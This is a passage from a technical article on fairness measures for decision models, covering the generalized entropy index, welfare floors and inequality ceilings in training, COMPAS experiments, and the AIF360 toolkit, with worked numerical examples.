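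At α = 2, the index is 0.333 for refusing everyone, 0.167 for the coin and 0.047 for accepting everyone. Speicher and colleagues show that accepting everyone is the fairest option in this kind of case, but that its accuracy can be arbitrarily poor by comparison. If only one person in 100 deserves a loan, lending to everyone is wrong 99 times, but its index is 0.001, compared with 0.005 for refusing everyone.

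The same thing happens with realistic data. Speicher and colleagues trained three common kinds of classifier on records of 5,786 COMPAS defendants, using five features to predict who would not reoffend within two years. About 55% of the defendants had this favourable label. They split the data at random ten times, each time training on 70% and testing on the remaining 30%, and averaged the results. The table also includes two rules that need no training and whose scores depend only on the 55% figure.

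| Rule | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 55% | 0.059 |
| Random forest | 65% | 0.134 |
| Logistic regression | 66% | 0.145 |
| Support vector machine | 67% | 0.151 |
| Refuse everyone | 45% | 0.611 |

Accepting everyone gives 55% of people a benefit of 1 and 45% a benefit of 2. The average is 1.45 and the variance 0.2475, so the index is 0.2475/(2 × 1.45<sup>2</sup>) = 0.059. Refusing everyone gives 55% of people a benefit of 0 and 45% a benefit of 1. The variance is the same, but the average is 0.45, so the index is about ten times as large.

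Among the first four rules, the index rises with accuracy. The differences between the trained models are small and seem to come from how lenient each model is. Calculated from the rounded figures, the number of undeserved favours minus the number of wrongful refusals was about 12% of the number of defendants for the random forest, 7% for logistic regression and 4% for the support vector machine.

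Speicher and colleagues also varied the threshold. They ranked people by their estimated chance of having the favourable label and refused a growing share, starting with the lowest ranked. A hypothetical model that knew every label reached an index of zero when it refused exactly the people without the favourable label. With the real models, accuracy rose and then fell as they refused more people, while unfairness kept rising. This pattern appeared in both the COMPAS data and the Adult data, a set of 44,434 census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

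Better information can also increase unfairness. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants deserve a loan and a bank can't distinguish them from the other 10. The most accurate rule lends to everyone, which produces 10 mistakes and an unfairness index of 0.037. A new feature then picks out 19 applicants, 10 of whom don't deserve a loan. The most accurate rule now refuses all 19. This reduces the mistakes to nine, but all nine are refusals of deserving applicants, and the index rises to 0.049.

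A low index can come from few mistakes or from many acceptances. The average benefit helps to distinguish the two, because an average above 1 means that undeserved favours outnumber wrongful refusals. Publishing the index for accepting everyone also helps. At α = 2 with the standard benefit scores, that index never exceeds 0.0625, whatever share of people are deserving. In the COMPAS data, a model with equal numbers of both errors would have to classify about 88% of defendants correctly to match the index for accepting everyone.

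Speicher and colleagues criticize the similarity condition of Dwork and colleagues because releasing every defendant satisfies it. On Speicher and colleagues' own index, that policy isn't perfectly fair, but it ranks above all three of their trained models. One could defend this ranking because releasing every defendant wrongs none of them, but that defense conflicts with their criticism. The index is therefore unsuitable as the only goal of training, and comparing two models is clearest when both accept the same number of people.

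### How much of the unfairness lies between groups?

When Speicher and colleagues divided their results by race and gender, the between-group part was tiny. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the overall index reached almost 0.6 as they varied the threshold, but the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group share grew as they added age and formed finer groups. It also differed between models with similar accuracy and overall unfairness, and with some groupings it was much smaller for the random forest. They found no consistent link between accuracy and the between-group part.

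They conclude that methods for equalizing groups may address only a small fraction of the unfairness in a system. The figures support this arithmetically, but a small fraction can still be a serious disparity. The overall index of 0.6 comes from refusing nearly everybody. At the usual threshold the index was 0.145, of which 0.01 would be 7%. Because the index squares differences, even 0.01 can correspond to a wide gap between groups. Two groups of equal size would produce it if their average benefits were 0.86 and 1.14. In the first group, wrongful refusals would outnumber undeserved favours by 14% of its members, and in the second the reverse would hold.

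Reducing the between-group part can also increase total unfairness. Speicher and colleagues prove a version of this for ideal optimization. They compare the model with the lowest total unfairness at a required level of accuracy to a model that minimizes only the between-group part at the same level. If the second model has a lower between-group part, its within-group part must be higher by more than the difference, since otherwise the first would not have had the lowest total. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show that equalizing groups makes a model less fair than ordinary training would.

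To address that question experimentally, Speicher and colleagues used a 2017 method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues that reduces the gap in false negative rates between groups. The method limits the statistical association between a person's group and how far the model's mistakes lie from its decision boundary. They applied it to white and non-white COMPAS defendants, training a series of logistic regression models while tightening the limit in steps of 5% from its unconstrained value to zero.

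The between-group part fell as intended, but unfairness among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total unfairness rose as the limit was tightened from 80% to 60% of its original value, and at some settings it was higher than without any constraint. One plausible reason is that a model can equalize the rates by wrongly detaining more white defendants as well as by wrongly detaining fewer non-white ones. This result comes from one method on one dataset, so it shows that the side effect can happen but not how common it is. It also doesn't prove that the constraint was a mistake, because someone who thinks racial disparities are worse than other inequalities of the same size could accept more total unfairness in return for a smaller gap between groups.

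### Software and recent audits

Analysts can now compute all of this with standard software. In AIF360, a toolkit that IBM released in 2018, the function generalized_entropy_error takes the true and predicted labels and returns the index. It always uses the benefit ŷ − y + 1, and by default it sets α to 2 and treats label 1 as favourable. The investment company Fidelity offers another toolkit, Jurity, and its *About Algorithmic Fairness* gives the same benefit and formula. An analyst who accepts these defaults may not have considered whether the standard scores fit the case. To use other scores, the analyst can pass a list of benefits to AIF360's generalized_entropy_index function.

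Analysts can easily misuse the default favourable label. If a file uses 1 for defendants who reoffended, the analyst must set 0 as the favourable label. Otherwise, the function swaps the two types of error. If 55% of defendants deserve release, releasing everyone would then score 0.409 instead of 0.059, and detaining everyone would score 0.052 instead of 0.611.

Another AIF360 function returns the between-group part, and subtracting this from the total gives the within-group part. By default, the function compares every group that the protected attributes in the data define. If the analyst names a privileged group, the function merges all the others into one. For classifier 1, naming g1 as privileged would reduce the between-group part from 0.025 to zero, because g2 and g3 together also average 1. AIF360's main class for evaluating classifiers has both versions under similar names, so analysts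 should report which one they used.

The same class offers the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The current documentation correctly defines it as the square root of twice the index, which is 0.63 for classifier 1. Older AIF360 documentation defines it as twice the square root of the index, which would be 0.89, so figures from different versions may not be comparable.

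Some recent audits use the index with a different benefit. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* tests methods that link people in a network and draw the scores of linked people closer together. It scores a correct decision 1 and any mistake 0. If a is the model's accuracy, the average benefit is a and the variance is a(1 − a), so at α = 2 the index is

(1 − a)/(2a).

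This is 0.125 at 80% accuracy and 0.214 at 70%. Accuracy therefore determines the total, and only dividing it by group could add information.

The paper reports average changes from logistic regression across three datasets for five versions of the method. All five lost between 0.1 and 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, yet their index also fell, which the paper counts as an improvement in fairness. By the formula, a less accurate model has a higher index. The reported falls are also almost proportional to the lost accuracy, at about 0.1 for each percentage point. A reversed sign may be responsible, because the paper's general formula has α(1 − α) in place of α(α − 1), which makes the index negative at α = 2. Whatever the cause, the reported improvement is not good evidence that the methods are fairer.

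Analysts also apply these indices where no one is accepted or refused. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) studies models that predict people's preferences, for example which of two Montréal street scenes a person would prefer. It measures inequality in error across users. Using error instead of accuracy can change which model is more unequal. Suppose one model has error rates of 1% and 3% for two users, and another has 20% and 30%. Measured on errors, the first is about six times as unequal (0.125 against 0.02). Measured on accuracy, the second is about forty times as unequal (0.0022 against 0.00005). Using errors also reverses the meaning of α, since a low α then gives more weight to the users whom the model serves best.

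In medicine, accuracy is a more natural benefit, because every patient wants a correct result. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) audited 18 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The researchers ran each model on 648 patients and analysed the results for 576 of them. They scored the models' outlines against experts' outlines on seven performance measures, then computed seven inequality indices across patients, including generalized entropy at α = 2 and an Atkinson index.

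Newer and more accurate models tended to perform more equally across patients, and the same model ranked first for both performance and equality. The association was imperfect, and no model came with a guarantee of equal performance. Differences between patients explained 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure and the part of the tumour, while the choice of model explained 4% to 22%. A hospital that switched to the best model would therefore still serve some patients much worse than others.

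For indices that can't handle zeros, Ruffle and colleagues shift the scores so that the lowest is 0.000001. This changes little if the lowest score was already zero. But if three patients had scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, such a shift would raise generalized entropy at α = 2 from 0.005 to 0.33, so an analyst should apply it only when there are zeros to remove.

Ruffle and colleagues note that inequality indices can't show the source of an inequality in detail, and they used regression to look for it. Performance varied with tumour type and grade, the extent of surgery and, to a lesser degree, sex. Decomposing the index by diagnosis would give a first indication of such differences, but it could easily understate them here. About 90% of the patients had glioblastoma and only 55 had another diagnosis, so even a large gap in average performance would add little to the between-group part.

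## Training a model with a minimum level of welfare

Because accepting everyone maximizes welfare, Heidari and colleagues keep accuracy as the goal of training and treat welfare as a requirement. They look for the model h that solves this problem:

minimize loss(h), subject to (1/n) Σ b<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> ≥ τ.

The number τ is the welfare floor. If the most accurate model already reaches it, the floor has no effect. Otherwise the developer gives up some accuracy to reach it.

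### Why the floor can be easy to impose

A linear model multiplies each of a person's features by a weight and adds up the results. The prediction is θ·x, where x is the vector of features and θ is the vector of weights that training finds. One feature is always 1, so its weight, the intercept, shifts every prediction by the same amount.

The training problem is easy to solve if it is convex. For the floor, this means that if two sets of weights both satisfy it, any mixture of the two does as well. This holds when benefits are positive and linear in the prediction and α is between 0 and 1:

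1. Each prediction is linear in the weights, so a model halfway between two others makes predictions halfway between theirs.
2. Each benefit is linear in the prediction, so everyone's benefit is also halfway.
3. The curve b<sup>α</sup> flattens as b grows, so its value at the halfway benefit is at least the average of its values at the two ends.
4. This is true for every person, so it is true of the average. If both models have an average welfare of at least τ, the halfway model does too.

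Suppose α is 0.5. One model gives two people benefits of 0.5 and 1.7, and another gives them 1.7 and 0.5. Average welfare is 1.005 under both. Halfway between the two models, each person has a benefit of 1.1 and average welfare is 1.049. With α = 2 the argument fails, because the benefits (0, 2) and (2, 0) both have an average welfare of 2, while their midpoint, (1, 1), has an average welfare of 1.

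If the loss is also convex, every local optimum is a global optimum, so a solver can find the best solution efficiently. The floor also adds only one constraint, however many people there are. The similarity condition of Dwork and colleagues needs one for every pair of people, or about 13.9 million for a dataset of 5,278.

### Predicting an amount

For linear regression with the benefit ŷ − y + 1, the problem is

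minimize Σ (θ·x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, subject to Σ (θ·x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub> + 1)<sup>α</sup> ≥ τn.

The loss is the squared error, which is convex, so the whole problem is convex. However, if a prediction is more than 1 below the label, the benefit is negative and its square root, for example, is undefined. Requiring θ·x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub> + 1 ≥ 0 for every person i prevents this, and the problem stays convex because these constraints are linear.

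A perfect model gives everyone a benefit of 1, so its average welfare is 1 for every α. Ordinary regression with an intercept makes errors that average zero, so its average benefit is also 1. The benefits are unequal, though, which makes its average welfare a little lower. For example, if three people have benefits of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, average welfare at α = 0.5 is 0.997. No model whose predictions are correct on average can meet a welfare floor above 1.

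### How a model can meet the floor by raising every prediction

Heidari and colleagues prove that when the labels are an exact linear function of the features and τ is above 1, the best solution keeps all the weights of the perfect model and adds

τ<sup>1/α</sup> − 1

to the intercept. For τ = 1.1 and α = 0.5 this is 1.1<sup>2</sup> − 1 = 0.21. If labels run from 0 to 1, everyone's prediction rises by about a fifth of the scale, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.044.

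The paper verifies this with the standard conditions for an optimum, but a shorter argument also works. For a given average benefit μ, average welfare is highest when everyone has μ, so it can't exceed μ<sup>α</sup>. Meeting the floor therefore requires μ to be at least τ<sup>1/α</sup>, so predictions must exceed labels by at least τ<sup>1/α</sup> − 1 on average. The squared error is smallest when the excess is the same for everyone, which is possible because the labels are exactly linear.

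Something similar happens with imperfect data. When errors are small, average welfare depends almost entirely on the mean and variance of the benefits. Ordinary regression already finds the weights that minimize the variance, so the solver changes little except the intercept. It adjusts the other weights much only when errors are large or lopsided.

The higher intercept also lowers the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, even though the gaps between people stay the same. Adding 0.21 to benefits of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, for example, lowers the index from 0.0067 to 0.0046 at α = 0.5. A translation-invariant measure, such as Kolm's index, would not change.

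To detect the problem, a developer can compare the average prediction with the average label. A more informative check is to raise the ordinary model's predictions by the smallest constant that meets the floor, then compare the result with the model trained under the floor. If the two have nearly the same loss and inequality, the floor has only inflated the predictions.

Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, consider the same problem for yes-or-no decisions, where a model could avoid the harm of refusing people by selecting everyone. They note that selection can also do harm, as when a borrower defaults or a healthy patient has an invasive test, and that resources are limited. They therefore cap the share of people the model selects. The equivalent for regression is a cap on the average prediction, which is a linear constraint and keeps the problem convex.

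Such a cap also turns the welfare floor into a limit on inequality. If the average prediction can't exceed the average label, μ is at most 1 and the Atkinson index is at most 1 − τ<sup>1/α</sup>, or about 0.02 for τ = 0.99 and α = 0.5. Without a cap, the guarantee is much weaker. For example, if 71% of people deserve 0 and the rest deserve 1, a model that predicts the opposite for everyone still meets a floor of 1 at α = 0.5, with an Atkinson index of 0.29. A reviewer of the paper by Heidari and colleagues asked what theoretical evidence supported the claim that a welfare floor often limits inequality. The evidence is their result that welfare and the Atkinson index agree when average benefits are equal, and only a constraint on the average ensures this condition.

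But a drawback of the cap is that if ordinary regression misses the floor, other linear models with the same average prediction will probably miss it too, because ordinary regression already has the smallest variance. The developer then needs better features or a more flexible kind of model.

### Predicting yes or no

In their classification experiment, Heidari and colleagues write the labels as 1 and −1. With the benefits of 0, 1 and 1.5 that they chose for COMPAS, average welfare is

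1 − (share wrongly refused) + (1.5<sup>α</sup> − 1) × (share wrongly favoured).

At α = 0.8, each undeserved favour offsets 0.38 of a wrongful refusal. For yes-or-no decisions, the minimum welfare level therefore limits a weighted count of mistakes, and α only sets how much an undeserved favour counts relative to a wrongful refusal.

The difficulty is that the decision is sign(θ·x), which is 1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. A small change in the weights usually changes no decisions at all, and then suddenly changes one. This makes the constraint non-convex and gives a solver no slope to follow. Heidari and colleagues therefore replace the decision in the benefit function with θ·x/5, and solve

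minimize (1/n) Σ log(1 + e<sup>−y<sub>i</sub>θ·x<sub>i</sub></sup>), subject to (1/n) Σ b(y<sub>i</sub>, θ·x<sub>i</sub>/5)<sup>α</sup> ≥ τ and ‖θ‖<sup>2</sup> = 1.

The loss is the logistic regression loss, and ‖θ‖<sup>2</sup> is the sum of the squared weights. Without the condition on θ, multiplying all the weights by ten could raise the measured benefit without changing any decision. Dividing by 5 is meant to keep the scaled score between −1 and 1, so that no benefit is negative. This is guaranteed only if nobody's feature vector is longer than 5, and one extreme feature value could make a vector exceed that length.

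The constraint ‖θ‖<sup>2</sup> = 1 is not convex. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared length of only 0.5. The claim by Heidari and colleagues that developers can solve the problem "efficiently and exactly" therefore holds for the regression problem but not for this one as written. Replacing "=" with "≤" makes the constraint convex. If the solution to the relaxed problem has length 1, it also solves the original.

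Even then, the solution is exact only for the scaled scores. A deserving defendant with a score of 1 is counted as having a benefit of 0.6, although the model releases that person and the true benefit is 1. With a score of −1, the counted benefit is 0.4 and the true benefit is 0. The next table shows how much the counted and true benefits can differ for a whole population when 45% of defendants are undeserving, α is 0.8, and only the intercept is nonzero.

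| Intercept | Decision | Welfare by the scaled scores | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release everyone | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| −1 | Detain everyone | 0.78 | 0.45 |

A floor of 0.75 on the scaled scores would therefore allow a model that detains everyone.

Other researchers have found similar gaps when they replaced decisions with smooth scores in group fairness constraints. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a model can satisfy many of the usual substitute constraints and still be "surprisingly unfair". Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* that unbounded scores are especially unreliable because people far from the decision boundary have too much influence. The limit on the weights reduces that problem here. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports a better trade-off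 between fairness and accuracy from a convex approximation that follows the true problem more closely.

The size of the gap depends on the substitute. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), models trained with a smoothed step function came close to the intended limit on group differences, while models trained with an S-shaped sigmoid curve missed it by a wide margin. When the limits were tight, rescaling the substitutes brought the results much closer to them. A developer should compute welfare from the trained model's actual decisions and adjust the welfare floor on the scores until those decisions produce the intended welfare.

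### Choosing τ and α

No value of τ corresponds to perfect fairness, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer has to compare the effects of different values. It is sensible to start with τ at the welfare of the ordinary model, because any lower minimum has no effect. The developer can then raise τ in small steps and record the loss, the average benefit and the number of each kind of mistake. In the example with exactly linear labels, raising τ from 1.10 to 1.11 at α = 0.5 adds about 0.01 to the average squared error. For a convex problem, solvers usually report the rate at which the loss rises with τ as the constraint's multiplier.

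The same τ requires different levels of benefit at different values of α. In regression, a floor of 1.1 raises predictions by an average of at least 0.13 if α is 0.8, 0.21 if it is 0.5 and 0.61 if it is 0.2. It is therefore better to choose an equally distributed equivalent e, the equal benefit that would produce the required welfare, and set τ = e<sup>α</sup>. Otherwise, comparing values of α mixes the effect of greater aversion to inequality with the effect of requiring more benefit.

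*When to Ask a Question* (2026), which applies the same family of welfare functions to generative AI tools, names three natural choices of α: the sum of benefits (α = 1), their product (α = 0) and the benefit of the worst-off person (α → −∞). The floor remains convex for α ≤ 0 if all benefits are positive. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) questions whether α should be the same at every level of welfare. In its welfare functions, the aversion to inequality depends on that level, so a triage rule can put more weight on the total when welfare is low. The power family can't do this, because the common-scale axiom requires the same trade-offs at every level.

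A floor can also be impossible to meet, except in regression without a cap, where the intercept can always rise. In classification, welfare can't exceed what a model achieves by accepting everyone, which is 1.17 in the example above. A cap lowers this limit considerably. If a model may accept no more people than deserve it, undeserved favours can't outnumber wrongful refusals, and a true welfare of 0.95 at α = 0.8 then requires an accuracy of at least 84%. The COMPAS models of Speicher and colleagues reached 65% to 67%. A solver can detect that no solution exists when the problem is convex, but with the unit-length version, a failed search could also mean that the solver got stuck.

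Cousins notes that a model can satisfy a constraint on the training data but violate it in the wider population. No general limit exists on how much data is needed to tell whether constraints are feasible. A developer should therefore measure welfare on people who weren't in the training data, and leave a margin above the minimum. For a COMPAS model with 17% false positives and 17% false negatives, the standard error of average welfare at α = 0.8 is about 0.014 on a test set of 1,000 people.

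### The experiments of 2018

Heidari and colleagues tried the method on two datasets. One contained 5,278 COMPAS defendants, with features such as age, gender, race, charge severity and number of earlier offences. The other, Crime and Communities, described 1,994 American communities with 101 features each. Its label was the violent crime rate, reversed so that higher meant better. A community therefore counted as benefiting when the model underestimated its crime rate, which is debatable if the estimate determines how much help with policing the community gets.

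The groups were defendants of different races in the first dataset, and communities with and without a non-white majority in the second. The table shows what happened as τ rose.

| Measure | COMPAS | Crime and Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fell | Fell |
| Atkinson index | Fell | Fell |
| Group gap in wrongful refusals (or in how far predictions were too low) | Fell to zero | Fell to zero |
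| Group gap in undeserved favours (or in how far predictions were too high) | Fell to zero | Fell, but not to zero |
| Group gap in acceptance rates (or in average predictions) | Fell to zero | Fell, then rose again |
| Violations of similarity-based fairness | Fell to zero | Fell, then rose to about the initial level |

The intercept kept rising on both datasets. On COMPAS, the weight for being male started negative and became positive at higher floors. Smaller values of α reduced accuracy more and made inequality fall faster, though for floors above 1 some of this effect is due to the scale of τ.

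The zeros in the COMPAS column are less impressive than they look, because they appeared when the model accepted almost everyone. At that point no group has any wrongful refusals, and every undeserving person is accepted, so both groups' false positive rates reach 100% and the gap between them disappears.

In the crime data, the violations rose again because of the intercept. Heidari and colleagues measured a violation as the amount by which two communities' predictions differed more than their true labels did. Adding a constant to all predictions changes neither these differences nor the difference between group averages. At high floors the model met the requirement mainly by adding a constant, so both measures returned to high values. The earlier fall must have had another cause, such as changes in the other weights. The experiments support the claim that inequality tends to fall as the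 floor rises, but some of that fall is the arithmetic effect of a higher average.

One advantage of a welfare floor over constraints that equalize groups is that a model that meets the floor always provides at least that much welfare on the training data. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) shows that tightening an equalizing constraint can reduce accuracy without improving the results for either group. But the floor applies to the population's total welfare, so one group's gains can make up for another's losses. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) proposes a separate minimum for each group, such as the share of cancers that a screening program must detect. Goethals and colleagues prove that if the number of positive decisions is limited, minimizing the harm to the worst-off group equalizes harm across groups.

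### Why the measures conflict

Heidari and colleagues also worked out which model is best by each measure. The table gives their results for yes-or-no decisions. With full information, some available model predicts every label correctly. With limited information, a model can at best predict the correct probability that people with given features are deserving.

| Measure | Best model with full information | Best model with limited information |
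|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Predict every label correctly | Predict the more likely label |
| Welfare | Accept everyone | Accept everyone |
| Atkinson index | Predict every label correctly | Accept everyone |
| Similarity-based fairness | Same decision for everyone | Same decision for everyone |
| Gap in acceptance rates | Same decision for everyone | Same decision for everyone |
| Gap in false positives | Refuse everyone, or predict every label correctly | Refuse everyone |
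| Gap in false negatives | Accept everyone, or predict every label correctly | Accept everyone |

With limited information, the same model is best by both welfare and the Atkinson index, which helps explain why inequality fell on COMPAS as the minimum level of welfare rose. In regression, giving everybody the highest possible prediction takes the place of accepting everybody.

For yes-or-no decisions, accepting everyone closes the gap in false positive rates between groups, just as refusing everyone does, as the COMPAS results of Heidari and colleagues show. They therefore overstate the conflict with welfare when they conclude that closing the gap requires refusing everyone. The conflict is real if the aim is few false positives rather than an equal rate of them in each group.

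### Later uses of welfare in training

No replication of these experiments seems to have appeared, and several later methods put welfare into the objective instead of a constraint. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, suggest minimizing

loss − λ × welfare,

where λ is the weight on welfare. For a convex problem, every floor that some model can exceed corresponds to some λ with the same solution, so the main difference is what the developer has to choose. A floor guarantees a level of welfare at an unknown cost in accuracy, while λ fixes the price and leaves the level open.

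Chen and Hooker's other suggestion avoids inflated predictions. A lender first trains a model solely to predict each applicant's chance of repaying accurately. The lender then chooses the loan amounts that maximize welfare within its budget. Raising every prediction would serve no purpose in the first step, and the budget prevents the lender from approving everyone in the second.

Two other papers start from the veil of ignorance. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) minimizes the expected disutility of prediction errors for a risk-averse person, so it has no minimum level of welfare to set. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, shows that computers can efficiently optimize a wider class of such objectives under mild conditions. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) uses a concave welfare function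 to guide rejected applicants who compete for limited places. It reports that this can considerably improve the worst-off person's outcome while reducing total welfare only marginally. Because places are limited, the method can't raise welfare by giving everyone more.

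## Training a model with a maximum level of inequality

Instead of requiring a minimum level of welfare, a developer can limit inequality directly by solving

minimize loss(h), subject to I<sub>α</sub>(b) ≤ γ,

where I<sub>α</sub> is the generalized entropy index and γ is the inequality ceiling. Speicher and colleagues used the index to measure finished models, and Jin and colleagues turned it into a training constraint. The problem is easy when a model predicts amounts and hard when it makes yes-or-no decisions.

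### Predicting an amount

Suppose that benefits are linear in the prediction and never negative. For α above 1, multiply both sides of the constraint by α(α − 1), add 1, take the αth root and multiply by the average benefit μ. The ceiling becomes

[(1/n) Σ b<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup>]<sup>1/α</sup> ≤ [1 + α(α − 1)γ]<sup>1/α</sup> × μ.

The left side is a power mean, an average that gives extra weight to large benefits. It equals μ when all benefits are the same and exceeds μ otherwise, so the ceiling limits how far it can rise above the ordinary mean. At α = 2 and γ = 0.02, the root mean square of the benefits can be at most 1.02 times their mean, so their standard deviation can be at most 20% of the mean.

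This condition is convex, by the same halfway argument as for the welfare floor. A model halfway between two linear models has an ordinary mean exactly halfway between theirs and a power mean at most halfway between theirs. For example, the benefits (0.8, 1.2) and (1.2, 0.8) both have an index of 0.02, and their midpoint, (1, 1), has an index of zero. At α = 2, the condition requires the length of the benefit vector to be at most a linear function of the weights. This is a second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers handle efficiently. For α below 1, the inequality reverses, so the power mean must be at least a fixed share of μ. The halfway model's power mean is then at least halfway between the other two, so the condition is still convex. It is also convex at α = 1.

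Adding the index to the loss as a penalty is less safe, because the index isn't convex. If one person has a benefit of 1 and another has 1 + t, the index at α = 2 keeps rising with t but never reaches 0.5, which a convex function can't do. A developer who prefers a penalty can penalize the amount by which the power mean exceeds its limit.

A ceiling on inequality is of limited use in linear regression. A model can meet it by raising every prediction, as it can with a welfare floor. Fixing the average benefit at 1 prevents this but leaves little to improve, because the index at α = 2 is then half the mean squared error, which ordinary regression already minimizes.

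### Why yes-or-no decisions are harder

The halfway argument fails for decisions. Suppose ten applicants should all be refused. Under the standard scores, a model that accepts all ten gives everyone a benefit of 2, and a model that refuses all ten gives everyone 1, so both have an index of zero. If the two models differ only in their intercepts, a model with an intercept halfway between theirs might accept five applicants and refuse five. Its index would then be 0.056, which exceeds a ceiling of 0.05 that the other two models meet.

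Jin and colleagues avoid this by letting the developer randomize. They choose a probability D<sub>h</sub> for each available classifier h and define the error and the index of the resulting lottery as weighted averages:

error(D) = Σ D<sub>h</sub> error(h), I<sub>α</sub>(D) = Σ D<sub>h</sub> I<sub>α</sub>(h).

The average error and the average inequality index are both linear in the probabilities of choosing each classifier, so the problem is convex even though each classifier gives only yes-or-no answers. Randomizing can also reduce the error. Suppose one classifier has 20% error and an index of 0.04, and another has 30% error and an index of 0.02. Only the second meets a ceiling of 0.03, but choosing between them with equal probability also meets it on average, with an average error of 25%.

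### The ceiling as a game

The next step replaces the ceiling with a price. The Lagrangian

L(D, λ) = error(D) + λ(I<sub>α</sub>(D) − γ)

charges λ for each unit of inequality above the ceiling. If the price is too low, the best lottery breaks the ceiling, and if it is too high, the lottery gives up accuracy for no reason. Finding the right price amounts to solving a game in which a learner picks classifiers to make L small and an opponent, called Nature, picks λ to make it large. Because L is linear in λ, Nature needs only two moves, a price of zero and a maximum price λ<sub>max</sub>.

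The program plays both sides with the Hedge algorithm of Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, which gives more weight to moves that have paid off. Both of Nature's moves start with a weight of 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Nature draws one of the two prices at random, in proportion to their weights.
2. The learner finds the classifier that minimizes error + λ × index at that price.
3. The program multiplies each price's weight by (1 + κ)<sup>l</sup>, where κ is a small step size and l is the value of L for that classifier and price, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

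The high penalty gains weight relative to a penalty of zero when the classifier's inequality exceeds the limit, and loses weight when the inequality is well below it. After T rounds, the program returns a randomized classifier that selects each classifier with probability equal to the share of rounds in which the learner chose it.

Jin and colleagues state two guarantees for a chosen tolerance ν. The error is at most 2ν above the best possible, and the index is at most

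γ + (1 + 2ν)/λ<sub>max</sub>.

With the values they use in their experiments, λ<sub>max</sub> = 20 and ν = 0.005, the index may exceed the ceiling by 0.05, which is a lot. For example, with α = 2 and benefits of 3, 8 and 13, one of the sets they test, a model of COMPAS defendants that makes 17% false positives and 17% false negatives has an index of 0.066. Releasing everyone, when 45% are undeserving, has an index of 0.029. The difference between the two is 0.037, which is less than the permitted excess.

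Raising λ<sub>max</sub> tightens the guarantee, but the number of rounds required grows roughly with the square of λ<sub>max</sub>. For α = 2, γ = 0.03 and benefits of 5, 10 and 15, the formula for T gives about 740 million rounds. Much of this comes from a loose estimate of the largest possible index, which the paper puts at 4 but is really 0.167. Using the correct value reduces the number of rounds to about 2.7 million.

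The guarantee on error has a more serious problem. In the algorithm as written, the learner only ever responds to a price of zero or λ<sub>max</sub>, so unless there are ties, the final lottery contains at most two classifiers. These may not be the right two. Suppose the ceiling is 0.03 and three classifiers are available:

| Classifier | Error | Index | Error + 20 × index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 0.06 | 1.40 |
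| Moderate | 21% | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Lenient | 40% | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The moderate classifier is the best choice, but the learner never picks it. It picks the ordinary classifier when the penalty is zero and the lenient one when the penalty is 20. The weights settle where the average index is about 0.03, with the ordinary classifier used a quarter of the time and the lenient one the rest. The average error is then 35%, above the guaranteed maximum of 22%.

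The proof relies on a theorem about the weighted average of the two prices, but in the algorithm the learner responds to the single price that Nature drew. Giving the learner the weighted average instead would fix this. The learner would then choose the moderate classifier at any price between 0.33 and 19. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), which introduced a similar game for group fairness, uses averaged prices of this kind. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) offers a way to find randomized classifiers without the game. It adds an entropy term to the risk, which makes the problem of finding the prices smooth, and shows that the size of this term controls how much accuracy the method loses.

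### What the learner has to be able to do

The second step of each round assumes an oracle, a procedure that always finds the classifier with the lowest sum of error and weighted inequality. This is a strong assumption, because even minimizing error alone can be very hard for yes-or-no classifiers. The index adds a further difficulty, since the effect of one more wrongful refusal depends on how many other mistakes the classifier makes. Every mistake changes the average benefit, so the learner can't assign a fixed penalty to each person's mistake and run an ordinary training program.

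Jin and colleagues approximate the oracle by training one logistic regression and trying 201 thresholds on its estimated probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005. The learner picks the threshold with the lowest total. Any guarantee then holds only relative to these 201 rules, which all rank people in the same order. A different ranking might be both fairer and more accurate, but the method would not find it.

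With only 201 candidate rules, it's simpler for a developer to skip the game, compute each rule's error and index, and pick the most accurate rule whose index is below the ceiling. If a lottery is acceptable, a program can check every pair of rules, because the best lottery never needs more than two. Neither method requires choosing λ<sub>max</sub>, ν or the number of rounds.

### The experiments

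Jin and colleagues tested their method on four datasets: the Adult census records, COMPAS defendants who were white or African American, law students taking the bar exam, and the Dutch census. They trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest, with α set to 0, 1 and 2. They fixed the step between benefits at 5 and usually gave a correct decision a benefit of 8, 9 or 10. They ran each lottery 10,000 times on the test data and plotted the average error and index against γ.

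As the ceiling rose, error generally fell and the index rose. The trade-off was steeper at low values of α. With a strict ceiling, scoring a correct decision 8 led to noticeably more errors than scoring it 9 or 10 at α = 0, but not at α = 2.

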